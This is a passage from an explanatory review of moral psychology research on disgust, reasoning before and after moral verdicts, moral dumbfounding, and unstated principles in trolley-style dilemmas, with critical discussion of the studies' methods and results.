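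Schnall, Haidt and two colleagues followed with four experiments in *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008). They exposed participants to a "fart spray", sat them at a filthy desk, had them recall a disgusting experience, or showed them a film scene of a man searching a foul toilet. The smell made participants' moral judgments harsher, while the other three methods did so only for people who pay close attention to their own bodily sensations.

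Landy and Goodwin then collected every study they could find, published or not, in which researchers had induced disgust unrelated to the acts people were judging. Across 50 studies, disgust made moral judgments harsher by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, a small effect that explains about 0.3 per cent of the variation in people's judgments. The effect was 0.17 in the published studies and 0.03 in the unpublished ones, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Published studies with small samples also tended to report larger effects, a common sign that studies finding no effect have gone unpublished. When Landy and Goodwin used a standard method to fill in the apparently missing studies, the estimated effect fell to −0.01.

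Even 0.11 may be too high an estimate of disgust's effect. Participants seated at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter for providing it, and those shown the toilet scene may disapprove of the man in it. In either case, a moral reaction as well as disgust could have carried over to the next judgment.

Within that average, disgusting tastes and smells had larger effects than pictures or memories. One of the largest came from an experiment in which 57 people drank a herbal bitter, fruit punch or water before judging six stories. Those given the bitter drink judged more harshly than the others by more than a full standard deviation. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in 11 studies. The effects were much smaller, and some ran in the opposite direction. In one analysis,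 the bitter drink led to harsher judgments than water, but not than fruit punch. Overall, the data favoured the hypothesis of no effect.

Other replications have also found little or no effect. Two earlier experiments had suggested that feeling clean makes people more lenient in their moral judgments. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan repeated them with larger samples in *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* and found effects of −0.01 and 0.01 standard deviations, down from −0.60 and −0.85. Schnall objected in *Clean Data* that so many participants in the replications gave the most severe rating that there was little room for an effect to appear. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the bitter drink results or the meta-analysis. Johnson, Wortman and colleagues later found no direct effect of disgust, and no sign that either of two factors they tested had hidden one in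 some people.

The dispute has not ended. The team behind the 2008 experiments answered the meta-analysis in *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings Then Drew the Wrong Conclusions*, and Landy and Goodwin replied in *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate*. *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment*, by Gray, MacCormack and colleagues, reports that some later work has found an effect after taking into account how easily each person feels disgust. People who are easily disgusted tend to be harsher moral judges. *Specificity Versus Generality*, by Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), put the correlation at .23, using data from 72,443 people. But Landy and Goodwin point out that strict people may notice more to be disgusted by, such as a neighbour failing to clean up after a dog.

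If there is an effect, it may not be specific to disgust. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people judge offences while holding one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. The ice water produced the harshest verdicts. Gray and colleagues dampened feelings instead of provoking them. In a double-blind study, they gave some participants propranolol, a drug that reduces bodily arousal, and others a placebo. The drug had no direct effect on moral judgments, but it changed how much people's ratings of disgustingness counted towards their verdicts on unusual acts, such as sex with a corpse.

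These studies give little support to the idea that an unrelated feeling can substantially change a moral verdict. They are weaker evidence against the idea that verdicts come before reasoning, because a verdict can be quick and unreasoned without being a gut feeling. Gray and colleagues argue that people often perceive harm this way. Landy and Goodwin say that their results can't settle the larger debate, and that a feeling about the act itself may matter more than one caused by a bad smell. Haidt counts intuition as a form of cognition, so his model is less vulnerable to these results, but for the same reason the disgust experiments never gave it much support.

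### Reasoning that happened earlier

Several critics accept that moral verdicts often come quickly but dispute what follows from this. David Pizarro and Paul Bloom argued in *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions* (2003) that earlier reasoning shapes fast intuitions, and that people outside the laboratory do deliberate about real moral dilemmas. For example, a woman might give up meat at twenty after weeks of reading about farming. At forty, eating a steak strikes her as wrong before she has had time to think. Her reaction fits the definition of an intuition, but she would not have it without her earlier reasoning.

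Fine's *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?* (2006) develops this reply with research on stereotypes. She also argues that reasoning can interrupt an automatic judgment before it becomes a verdict. In an experiment that Haidt had cited in his own support, participants saw words linked to a negative stereotype of Black people, too briefly to notice them, and then rated an ambiguous character as more hostile. But later experiments found that people can resist this kind of influence. When researchers first brought personality traits to participants' minds and gave them a reason to judge a stranger accurately, the traits no longer affected the judgment. The effect returned when participants had to rehearse a string of digits at the same time, so resisting it must have taken attention.

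These are impressions of strangers, which are at most closely related to moral verdicts. The social intuitionist model also allows for such cases, because under it a person with enough motivation and attention can override an intuition. How often this happens is still disputed, and we can't learn that from an experiment that supplies the motivation.

The claim about earlier reasoning is harder to reconcile with Haidt's account. Fine argues that a reasoned judgment can become automatic with repetition. To show how this might begin, she describes research on people who notice that their reactions to a stereotyped group fall short of their own standards. They feel guilty, and the researchers propose that this guilt helps them recognize similar situations in future and catch the reaction sooner. Haidt thinks intuitions come mainly from evolution, custom and a person's peers in late childhood,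 and that an adult's private arguments do little to form them.

If Pizarro, Bloom and Fine are right, we have to be more careful about calling a justification false. When asked why the steak seems wrong, the woman will mention the suffering of animals. She didn't think of suffering a moment ago, so her answer may be wrong as a report of what just went through her mind, but it correctly explains why she reacts that way. An experimenter who looks only at the moment of judgment would call her reason post hoc and miss that it led her to develop the reaction twenty years earlier.

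Fiery Cushman's *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) argues that reasons made up after an act can be useful even though they didn't cause it. Habits, instincts and social norms guide much of what people do, without any calculation about how to get what they want. When people act from one of these and then make up beliefs and desires that would have made the act reasonable, their explanation of why they acted is false. But the habit, instinct or norm may have contained useful information, and the explanation puts that information into a form they can reason with. Suppose Nora refuses a gift from a supplier out of vague reluctance, and afterwards decides that she refused because gifts make people partial. The belief that gifts make people partial didn't cause her refusal, but it may still be true, and she can now apply it to a free lunch or a job for her nephew.

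On Cushman's account, a principle that someone confabulates to justify her past verdicts can still shape her later ones, which matters for the consequences test. The account is less comforting when the original response came from prejudice, because someone who rationalizes a dislike of foreigners also ends up with a principle she can apply to new cases.

### Thinking of reasons before the verdict

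Haidt proposed a way to test whether reasoning comes after the verdict. If it does, interfering with reasoning should worsen the reasons people give but leave their verdicts unchanged. The results have been inconsistent. In dilemmas about harming one person to save several, time pressure has made people less willing to approve the harm in some studies, more willing in others, and has made no difference in others still. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) reviews this work and compares the verdicts of participants asked to think of reasons before deciding with those of people who went with their gut.

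They also changed how to score the answers. Suppose a ship's officer can seal a flooding compartment, which will drown one sailor but save ten. An officer who refuses may care about the rule against killing, may be indifferent to the ten, or may just dislike taking action of any kind. A single dilemma can't separate these explanations. The CNI model, named after consequences, norms and inaction, separates them by using four versions of each dilemma. In two versions a moral norm forbids the action, and in the other two a norm requires it. Within each pair, the action does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other. For the invented ship, the four versions might look like this:

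| What the officer could do | Judging by consequences | Judging by norms | Preferring inaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seal a door: one drowns, ten live | Act | Don't act | Don't act |
| Seal a door: one drowns, the cargo stays dry | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |
| Open a door: one lives, the cargo is ruined | Act | Act | Don't act |
| Open a door: one lives, ten drown | Don't act | Act | Don't act |

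The model treats each answer as the result of up to three stages. With probability C, the person answers according to the consequences. If not, then with probability N she answers according to the norm. If she follows neither, she chooses inaction with probability I and otherwise action. The chance that she approves of sealing the door to keep the cargo dry is therefore (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I), because both the consequences and the norm count against it. The chance that she approves of sealing it to save ten people is C plus the same product. Researchers find the values of C, N and I that best fit the answers to all four versions. These values describe patterns of answers, so a high N doesn't prove that anyone was thinking about a rule.

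Ng and colleagues gave 48 such dilemmas, 12 scenarios in four versions each, to 165 online workers in the United States, 249 students, and 503 people in Britain. Some participants had to think of reasons before answering and knew they would have to explain themselves at the end. In all three experiments, they were more sensitive to norms than people who relied on gut reactions. In the pooled data, N was .61 for those who thought of reasons and .56 for everyone else, while C was .26 and I was .54 in both groups.

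The British experiment included a third group, who paused to think about their intuitions instead of their reasons. Their N was .59, compared with .61 for those who went with their gut and .67 for those who thought of reasons. The three groups took about the same time to answer. So the higher N seems to have come from looking for reasons, not from slowing down or thinking harder.

Asking people for reasons in advance changed their verdicts, so reasons can affect a person's own moral judgments, and Haidt didn't claim otherwise. The experiments also count against the dual-process model, a popular alternative in which gut reactions produce the verdicts that follow norms and reflection produces those that serve the greater good. Looking for reasons pushed people towards the norms, and had no consistent effect on how much consequences mattered to them.

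The effect is small, and most verdicts stayed the same. In the pooled data, people who thought of reasons approved of breaking a norm for the greater good in 4.71 dilemmas out of 12, compared with 4.93 for the others, and the changes in the other three versions were similar in size. The effect shrank but did not disappear when the researchers removed five scenarios with possible flaws.

It is also unclear what the participants were doing when they looked for reasons. The researchers did not measure their thoughts, because asking people in the gut-reaction group about theirs might have prompted them to look for reasons too. Ng and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought more deeply about moral principles, or may have leaned towards whichever answer would be easier to defend, since people tend to think better of those who follow norms. In the second case, reasons did affect the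 verdict, but as predictions of what other people would accept. That would fit the social intuitionist model fairly well, because concern for what others think is a large part of the model.

The timing of reasons seems to matter as well. In a series of studies by Stanley and colleagues, which Ng and colleagues discuss, participants first decided what to do in a dilemma and then evaluated reasons for their choice, against it, or both. They rarely changed their minds, whichever reasons they read. So if Nora wants reasons to influence what she thinks of Ines, she should look for them before she tells her husband that it was wrong.

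## Do people keep moral verdicts they cannot justify?

When Nora's husband asked why it was wrong of Ines to read the diary, Nora found an answer. If he had refuted that and every other answer she gave, she might still have thought that Ines had done wrong. The social intuitionist model holds that verdicts come from intuition. If so, people should fairly often keep verdicts they cannot justify, because refuting reasons need not change a verdict that was never based on them. In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) set out to produce such cases, which are known as moral dumbfounding.

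### An interviewer with an answer to everything

Their best-known story is about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister travelling in France during a college vacation. One night they decide to make love because it would be a new experience. Julie is on the pill, and Mark also uses a condom. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and keeping the secret makes them feel closer. The researchers wrote the story so that nobody is harmed, because people in Western cultures usually cite harm when they condemn something.

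The participants were thirty students at the University of Virginia, and an interviewer argued with those who condemned the act. When they mentioned harm, the interviewer replied that there had been none, and when they called the act disgusting, that this didn't make it wrong. At the start, 20 per cent of participants thought Julie and Mark's act was OK, and by the end 32 per cent did. The other 68 per cent kept their verdict, and many fell back on saying that they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. In an interview with Sommers (2005), Haidt recalled that some had seemed puzzled and flustered, while others were "comfortably dumbfounded" and said the same thing with complete poise.

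This became one of the best-known demonstrations in moral psychology, although it appeared only as a departmental report from Lund University and never in a peer-reviewed journal. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* that the report also gave no specific measure of dumbfounding. The 68 per cent may therefore include people who stuck to their verdict simply because they thought the interviewer's objections were bad.

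### Did participants believe the story?

People find it hard to set aside what they already believe, so someone who thinks that incest ruins families may not believe that Julie and Mark felt closer afterwards. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, began by asking 24 students to rate how believable they found parts of the story, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the two would keep their secret (83 on average). They were much more doubtful that Julie and Mark would never do it again (37), that their relationship wouldn't suffer (25), and that nothing bad would come of it for them or those close to them (20). Every student rated at least one of these four claims at 40 or below.

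Haidt could have answered that the interviewer's arguments were meant to remove such doubts. So Royzman and colleagues interviewed 28 other students in much the same way and checked at the end what they believed. The 21 who condemned the act chose reasons from a list, which included both that the act would cause harm and that it could have caused harm. They could also add reasons, or choose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. The interviewer then went through the precautions Julie and Mark had taken and concluded that "it's a given that no harm has occurred or will occur".

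Nobody who heard this changed their verdict. The average number of reasons from the list fell from 2.04 to 0.28, and 15 of the 21 students chose the statement that they had no strong reason. The students appeared dumbfounded, but when the interviewer asked them directly, all 21 said they couldn't believe the act would have no bad consequences. Seventeen had given reasons that the interviewer's argument didn't address, such as that the act could have caused harm or that it broke a moral rule, and 15 of those students gave up at least one such reason. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 students, all of them agreed that they had been wrong to drop their reasons. Some couldn't say why they had done it, but most said they had felt pressed to or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could follow.

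These students were offered a ready-made admission of dumbfounding, which probably made it easier to choose. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that Haidt's participants were withholding reasons, but it shows that this kind of interview can't distinguish people who have run out of reasons from people who have stopped mentioning them.

To count the people who really had no reasons for their verdict, Royzman and colleagues gave 53 students three surveys over a semester. In the first, 68 per cent condemned what Julie and Mark did. Four weeks later, the students said whether they could believe that the act would do no harm, and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong in itself or only if someone gets hurt. Students could count as dumbfounded only if they accepted that Julie and Mark had done no harm and also thought that harmless violations are acceptable. Fourteen met both conditions,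 and ten of them had originally said that the act was OK.

The researchers interviewed the other four about the conflict in their answers. One changed her verdict, one gave up the view that harmless violations are acceptable, and one explained that by "not OK" he had only meant that society disapproves. The fourth admitted the conflict but didn't resolve it, which left one dumbfounded student out of 53, or about 2 per cent.

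### Is "it's just wrong" a reason?

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a reason. Haidt and his colleagues treated remarks such as "it's just wrong" as a sign of dumbfounding. In the first survey by Royzman and colleagues, 20 students gave answers of this sort, such as that incest is immoral. Four weeks later, these students were more likely than the others to say that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself. For them, "incest is wrong" may well have been a reason, because it stated a principle that covered the case.

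The 2000 study also included a test unrelated to morality. The researchers dipped a sterilized cockroach in a glass of juice or water and invited participants to drink from it. If someone refused, the experimenter argued that the insect carried no risk of disease, and took further refusal as a sign of dumbfounding. Royzman and colleagues object that the unpleasantness of drinking it is a good reason to refuse. It's harder to say whether disgust is a good reason to condemn what other people do in private, but some people sincerely think it is, and the interviewer ruled this reason out from the start.

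### Harm that didn't happen

In the survey of 53 students, belief in harm predicted condemnation better than disgust did. Disgust also predicted condemnation, but not after the researchers controlled for whether students believed the relationship would survive unharmed. These beliefs could have come from the verdict, however. Royzman and colleagues discuss research by Gray, Schein and Ward suggesting that people who see a wrong are quick to infer a harm. They accept that this may have happened, but reply that someone who sincerely believes an act is harmful has a reason to condemn it, wherever the belief came from. This is a good answer to whether the person has a reason, but it doesn't explain what produced the verdict.

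*A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) proposes that even people who believe the story, and accept that Julie and Mark did no harm, can condemn them for the risk they took. Julie and Mark didn't know beforehand that everything would turn out well. We likewise condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely, because of what might have happened.

To get a wider range of verdicts, Stanley and colleagues made Julie and Mark first cousins instead of siblings. Among 238 people, those who thought it more likely that harm could have resulted judged the act more wrong (a correlation of .64). The correlation was .42 for a story about Jennifer, a laboratory assistant who cooks and eats a piece of a donated body that is about to be discarded. But in a second group, disgust correlated more strongly with condemnation of the cousins than perceived risk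 did (.80 against .61), and correlations can't show which came first.

In a later experiment, 636 people read one of the two stories. Some then read three ways the act could have caused harm, such as contraception failing. Others read three irrelevant ways events could have gone differently, such as the cousins holidaying in Switzerland. Those who read about the harms judged both the cousins (5.04 against 4.57 on a 7-point scale) and Jennifer (6.46 against 6.11) more harshly. So giving people a reason to condemn these acts does increase their condemnation, but only slightly. Most of the condemnation was present without the reminder, either because people had already thought of the risks or because something else was responsible.

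Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022), in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, extend the harm-based explanation to taboos in general, arguing that what people see as harmful depends on their culture. The anthropologist Richard Shweder found that Brahmins in India condemned a son for eating chicken soon after his father's death, partly because they believed it would stop the father's soul from reaching the afterlife. An outsider might see only a broken food rule, but if an interviewer told the Brahmins that nobody had been harmed, they would think the interviewer had the facts wrong. They also spoke of polluting the soul and defiling the body, though, so harm to the father may not have been their only concern.

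### Agreeing with a reason after the fact

McHugh, McGann and colleagues replied in *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020) that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that one's verdict rests on it. In their example, Pat doesn't want to go swimming because changing and drying off is too much effort. When his friend John says the place will be crowded because there is a surfing competition on, Pat answers "Yeah exactly!", though the crowd had nothing to do with his decision. Students who read a survey question about damage to Julie and Mark's relationship may likewise have agreed with a reason that played no part in their verdict.

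They also noted that four of the 53 students had looked dumbfounded before the researchers interviewed them about their inconsistent answers, and only one still did afterwards. But confronting people with their inconsistencies puts social pressure on them to be consistent, and Royzman and colleagues had blamed dumbfounding itself on social pressure.

McHugh and colleagues used an online questionnaire, so there was no interviewer to please. Participants rated what Julie and Mark did, wrote down a reason for their rating and read several counterarguments. Then they read that the act had harmed no one and were asked, "how can there be anything wrong with what they did?" They could answer that there was nothing wrong, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". The researchers counted those who chose the last answer as dumbfounded. In three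 studies of 110, 111 and 502 people, between 17 and 19 per cent chose it.

The dispute is about which of these people to leave out because they had a reason after all. Royzman's rule leaves out anyone who agrees that they can't believe the act was harmless or that breaking norms is wrong in itself. McHugh's first rule leaves a person out only if she also wrote that reason down when first asked. McHugh's second rule adds that she must apply reasons about harm consistently, by also disapproving of activities that could harm the people taking part, including boxing and contact sports such as rugby.

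### One set of answers, three results

Suppose Nora fills in the questionnaire. She rates the act as wrong and writes, "It makes me feel ill." After the counterarguments, she answers that it's wrong but she can't think of a reason. She thinks breaking a norm is wrong only if someone gets hurt, but she can't believe that Julie and Mark's relationship will be unaffected. She has nothing against boxing.

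Under Royzman's rule, Nora isn't dumbfounded, because her expectation that the relationship will suffer counts as a reason. Under McHugh's first rule, she is dumbfounded, because she mentioned harm only after a question suggested it.

Now suppose she had written "They'll regret it" instead and kept all her other answers the same. Under McHugh's first rule, she would not count as dumbfounded, because she both gave a reason about harm and agreed with one later. The second rule would then put her back among the dumbfounded because she doesn't object to boxing, even though she had written down a reason.

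These choices make a large difference to the results. In the study of 502 people, the same answers gave these figures:

| Who is left out | People left in | Dumbfounded | Share of those left in | Share of all 502 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 502 | 88 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Those who agreed with a reason (Royzman) | 84 | 9 | 10.7% | 1.8% |
| Those who also wrote it down (McHugh, first rule) | 294 | 52 | 17.7% | 10.4% |
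| As above, but reasons about harm must also be consistent (McHugh, second rule) | 345 | 69 | 20.0% | 13.7% |

To find out which rule was more accurate, McHugh and colleagues looked at the people who saw nothing wrong with the act. These people can't be condemning it because of harm, so excluding them on that ground is a mistake. Royzman's rule wrongly excluded between 53 and 56 per cent of them in the three studies, and McHugh's first rule between 5 and 8 per cent.

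The comparison supports McHugh's rules less than it seems to. People who think an act is fine are unlikely to write that it was harmful when asked for their reason, so a rule that requires them to have written this will hardly ever exclude them. That low exclusion rate is little evidence about mistakes among people who condemn the act, the only people who can be dumbfounded. But the figures do count against Royzman's rule. If more than half of those who saw nothing wrong still agreed with one of the reasons for condemning the act, then agreeing with a reason is poor evidence that it determines a person's verdict.

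The boxing condition is hard to defend, because a person can consistently think that boxers may risk a broken nose but that a brother and sister shouldn't risk their relationship. In the study of 111 people, only one applied the harm principle consistently across all the questions. McHugh and colleagues conclude from this that no general harm principle underlies people's moral judgments, but concede that people may have narrower principles about particular kinds of harm.

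Royzman's rule probably underestimates how many people keep verdicts they cannot justify, because it counts any belief that would support the verdict as a reason, even if the person had never thought of it before. McHugh's rules probably overestimate the number, because they count people as having no reason if they have one but didn't think to write it down. A few participants may also have chosen "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" to avoid typing one.

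### Dumbfounding in China, India and the Middle East

Until recently, researchers had looked for dumbfounding only in Western samples. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, gave the task to students in China, to Indian graduates, and to a mixed group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. Because the stories about incest and cannibalism might have offended people in the mixed group, the researchers replaced them with two milder ones. The table shows the percentage of people who said the act was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason.

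| Story | China (42 people) | India (181) | Mainly Middle East and North Africa (253) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A man steals a drug to save his wife | 19 | 11 | 12 |
| Someone pushes a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley and save five people | 21 | 26 | 19 |
| Julie and Mark | 17 | 18 | not used |
| Jennifer eats human flesh | 31 | 24 | not used |
| A man breaks a promise to his dying mother | not used | not used | 9 |
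| A family eats its dog after a car has killed it | not used | not used | 16 |
| At least one of the four stories | 50 | 49 | 39 |

A second group of 123 Chinese students read only the story about Jennifer, and 38 per cent of them gave the dumbfounded answer. So people outside the West give this answer about as often as people in earlier studies. All the samples had links to universities, and the Indian and mixed groups answered in English, so they don't represent their countries well. These figures can't settle the dispute with Royzman, because the researchers didn't ask participants whether they believed the acts were harmless, and didn't exclude those who had a reason for their verdict.

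The trolley story also raises a doubt about what people mean when they say they have no reason for their verdict. In the Indian and mixed groups, more people said this about the trolley story than about any other, although the act it describes kills a man. Participants almost certainly noticed the death. It seems more likely that many of them meant they could think of no reason strong enough to answer the defence of the act that they had just read.

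### Having a reason without being able to give it

Some people keep a moral verdict while admitting they can't give a reason for it. In the study of 502 people, 377 still called Julie and Mark's act wrong after reading the counterarguments, and 88 of these (23 per cent) said they couldn't think of a reason. They may have tried to find one first. When McHugh and colleagues repeated the original interview in 2017, dumbfounded answers came with longer silences, more expressions of doubt and more attempts to find a reason.

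But people who cannot give a reason on the spot may still have one, as Stanley and colleagues point out. People rarely discuss incest or cannibalism, so they get little practice in explaining what is wrong with them. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, found that occupying people's minds with another task can make them less likely to give reasons. This suggests that finding a reason takes effort, and that some people who come up with nothing might have found one with more time or attention. Some people, though, may have no reason to find. McHugh and colleagues, whose theory treats moral judgment as categorization, suggest that people can learn to class an act as wrong without ever considering why.

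This affects how we should apply the reasons test. If Nora still condemns Ines after her husband has answered all her arguments, her verdict may still respond to reasons, because she may privately expect the boy to stop trusting his mother. Her verdict fails the test only if she accepts that none of her objections to the act still holds and condemns it anyway. In the study by Royzman and colleagues, at most one student in 53 did this.

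An interview is a poor way to find such people because it can reveal only the reasons a person is able and willing to put into words. A better test is to change the facts of the case and see whether the verdict changes. For example, the story could be changed so that Julie and Mark grew up in different families and first met in France. If someone condemned them much less in that version, she would seem to care about the damage to a family, even if she had never been able to say so.

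## Do people follow moral principles they cannot state?

If changing one fact in a story changes a person's verdict, her verdict depends on that fact, whether or not she can say so. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006), Cushman, Young and Hauser used this method to look for principles in people's verdicts, then asked the same people to explain themselves. They thought the interviews about Julie and Mark had skipped the first of these steps. Someone who condemns the pair may simply hold that incest is wrong and have no deeper principle to state. But when she judges two almost identical cases differently, something must account for the difference, and an experimenter can check whether her explanation does.

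### Evan, Dennis and the footbridge

The researchers tested whether people judge a harm more harshly when someone causes it by acting rather than by failing to act, when it is a means to a goal rather than a foreseen side effect, and when it involves touching the victim. They arranged their stories in 18 pairs, and the two stories in each pair differed in only one of these respects.

In one story, a boxcar is rolling towards five people on a railway track. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into its path, and the man's body slows the boxcar and saves the five. In the matching story, Dennis saves the five by pulling a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track, but the lever also drops a man off a footbridge onto that track, where the boxcar hits him. Evan and Dennis each kill one person and save five by pulling one lever, without touching anyone. The difference is that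 Evan's plan needs the boxcar to hit the man, while Dennis's would have worked even if the footbridge had been empty.

Visitors to a website rated such cases from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). On average, the 332 participants rated Evan's act half a point lower than Dennis's and 0.7 points lower than the inaction of Jeff, who lets the man fall when he could have pulled a lever to prevent it. They rated the act of Frank, who pushes the man with his own hands, about a point lower than Evan's. The average ratings differed in the predicted direction in all 18 pairs, and significantly in 17.

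The researchers then showed participants up to five pairs and asked them to explain any ratings that fitted the principle. An explanation counted as sufficient if it identified a real difference between the cases that could account for the ratings, even if it wasn't the difference the researchers had in mind. The last three columns of the table give shares of the 526 explanations they analysed.

| Principle | Average gap in ratings | Pairs rated as predicted | Sufficient explanation | Unsure how to explain | Denied any moral difference |
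| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful action is worse than harmful omission | 0.9 | about half | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Intended harm is worse than foreseen harm | 0.5 | about a third | 32% | 22% | 17% |
| Harm by contact is worse than harm without it | 0.5 | about a third | 60% | 4% | 13% |

The paper reports average ratings, not how many people followed each principle, so the third column is a rough estimate from the paper's other percentages. It suggests that on most of the intention and contact pairs, people either rated the two cases the same or rated them in the opposite direction from the principle. Those two principles describe the group's average better than they describe a typical member.

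Most people whose ratings fit the intention principle couldn't explain why. Some said they had no idea, and others said there was no moral difference between cases they had just rated differently. In 29 per cent of explanations, people said they had clicked the wrong button or relied on an assumption that wasn't in the story, such as that the harm might not happen. Cushman and colleagues think some of these explanations were confabulations, because people gave them less often for the action pairs, which used many of the same stories. But some may have been true, because people who see no difference between two cases can still rate them unevenly by accident. Fewer people saw no difference in the action pairs, so such accidents may have been rarer there.

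People could usually name physical contact as the difference, but some then rejected it as a reason. One wrote that they had probably been misled because pulling the line seemed more passive than pushing the man, and that this view was now hard to defend. The researchers doubt that anyone would reason from a rule about contact and then reject it a few minutes later. More likely, these people judged intuitively, worked out afterwards what had influenced them, and found it a poor reason.

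The action principle seems the most likely to be a rule that people consciously apply, since four explanations in five were sufficient. But people could have worked out this principle, too, after making their judgments. In *The Philosopher in the Theater*, Cushman and Greene describe a brain-imaging study of a region people use when they deliberately apply abstract rules. If people excused omissions by applying a rule, those who excused them most should have shown the most activity there. Instead, the activity was greatest in those who condemned omissions most. People seem to need deliberate effort to judge a harmful omission as bad as a harmful action, but not to judge the action as worse.

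### Double effect on a website

The 2007 study of double effect by Hauser and colleagues, with about 5,000 participants, had a similar design. In one case, Denise can turn a runaway train away from five people and onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, Frank can shove a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the train. Turning the train was permissible according to 89 per cent of those who read Denise's case first, while 11 per cent of those who read Frank's case first thought he could permissibly shove the man.

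The two cases differ in several ways, so the researchers wrote a more closely matched pair. Ned can throw a switch that sends the train briefly onto a side track, where it will hit a heavy man and slow down in time to save the five. Oscar can throw the same switch, but a heavy object behind the man will slow the train instead. Only Ned needs the man there to save the five. Fifty-six per cent thought it permissible for Ned to throw the switch, compared with 72 per cent for Oscar.

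These differences appeared in every group large enough to test, which meant 36 groups for Denise and Frank and 16 for Ned and Oscar, defined by characteristics such as age, sex, religion and schooling. This is weaker evidence of a universal principle than it may seem, because the groups overlapped, all the participants came through an English-language website, and more than four-fifths of those who judged Denise and Frank were in the United States. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) tested people in Eastern, Southern and Western countries and found that people in all three groups of countries objected to the use of personal force. It remained unclear whether force and intention combine in the same way in the Eastern and Southern countries as in the Western ones.

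The intention principle also depends on contact. Feltz and May (2017), in *The means/side-effect distinction in moral cognition*, pooled 101 results from 24,058 participants. They call the overall difference between judgments of harm as a means and harm as a side effect small, although at 0.87 standard deviations between groups it is large by the usual conventions. The difference varied mainly with whether the agent harmed the victim by personal contact, and they note that some studies without contact found no difference at all. The rule that best fits people's verdicts may therefore be messier than the philosophers' principle of double effect, giving weight to intention mostly when the agent harms the victim by personal contact.

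Hauser and colleagues also asked people to justify their verdicts. Of 597 people who approved of Denise's act and condemned Frank's, 267 left the answer blank or added an assumption, for example that a man's body can't stop a train. The researchers excluded these answers. Of the other 330 people, 30 per cent gave a sufficient justification, including 41 per cent of those who had read some moral philosophy and 27 per cent of those who hadn't.

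The Ned and Oscar cases were harder to study, because only 5.8 per cent of people judged them differently in a single session. So the researchers wrote to people who had read just one of the two cases and had condemned Ned or approved of Oscar. Of the 207 who judged the other case, about 20 weeks after their first answer, a third had now condemned Ned and approved of Oscar. After the researchers set aside answers that were blank or added assumptions, 23 justifications remained, and only three were sufficient.

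This last result is weaker than it looks. The researchers' choice of whom to contact meant that nobody could end up with the opposite combination, approving of Ned and condemning Oscar. Anyone who had merely changed their mind in the meantime would therefore have appeared to follow the principle without being able to state it. The result for Denise and Frank doesn't have this problem, and it is probably the best evidence here that people often can't explain a strong and widely shared pattern in their own moral judgments.

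### The comparison with grammar

Speakers follow rules they cannot state all the time. English speakers shorten "Frank is foolish" to "Frank's foolish", but they never shorten "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" to "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". Children get this right without being taught. According to Hauser, Young and Cushman in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, the rule is that the shortened "is" is too small a sound to stand alone and needs another word after it. Linguists discovered such rules by collecting speakers' judgments about which sentences sound right, not by asking them for the rules.

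The philosopher John Rawls suggested in 1971 that our sense of justice may be like our sense of grammar, so that describing it accurately would require principles well beyond the ones people cite in daily life. If he was right, Kohlberg's interviews were like asking a child why she can't say "Where Frank's?" and taking her answer as the rule she follows. Mikhail, a law professor, developed the comparison in *Elements of Moral Cognition*, where he considers whether people are born with a moral grammar and analyse actions with as little awareness as they analyse sentences.

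The comparison contains a modest claim, that people's verdicts follow rules they can't state. It also contains a much bolder one, that these rules are innate and belong to a mental faculty that exists for morality. The experiments bear mostly on the modest claim. Even there, the philosopher Ron Mallon objected that a rule can fit people's verdicts without being in their heads. In their reply, *On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) accepted this distinction. They were looking for rules in the head, but wrote that "at present we cannot say" whether they had found any.

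They also noticed a limit to the comparison. Learning the rule about "Frank's" doesn't change how anyone talks, even a linguist. But someone who learns which principle she has been following in her moral judgments can start to apply it on purpose, or decide that it is a bad principle and try to stop following it.

### Judging causes and intentions

Two of the same researchers, Cushman and Young (2011), later suggested in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations* that the patterns may come from a simple rule, such as that it is wrong to cause harm intentionally, combined with how people judge causes and intentions in moral and non-moral matters alike, rather than from special moral rules. People see someone who acts as more of a cause than someone who stands by, and they see an effect that a plan requires as more intended than a side effect. Applying a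 rule against intentionally causing harm would therefore lead them to judge harmful actions as worse than harmful omissions, and harm used as a means as worse than harm as a side effect, even though the rule mentions neither distinction.

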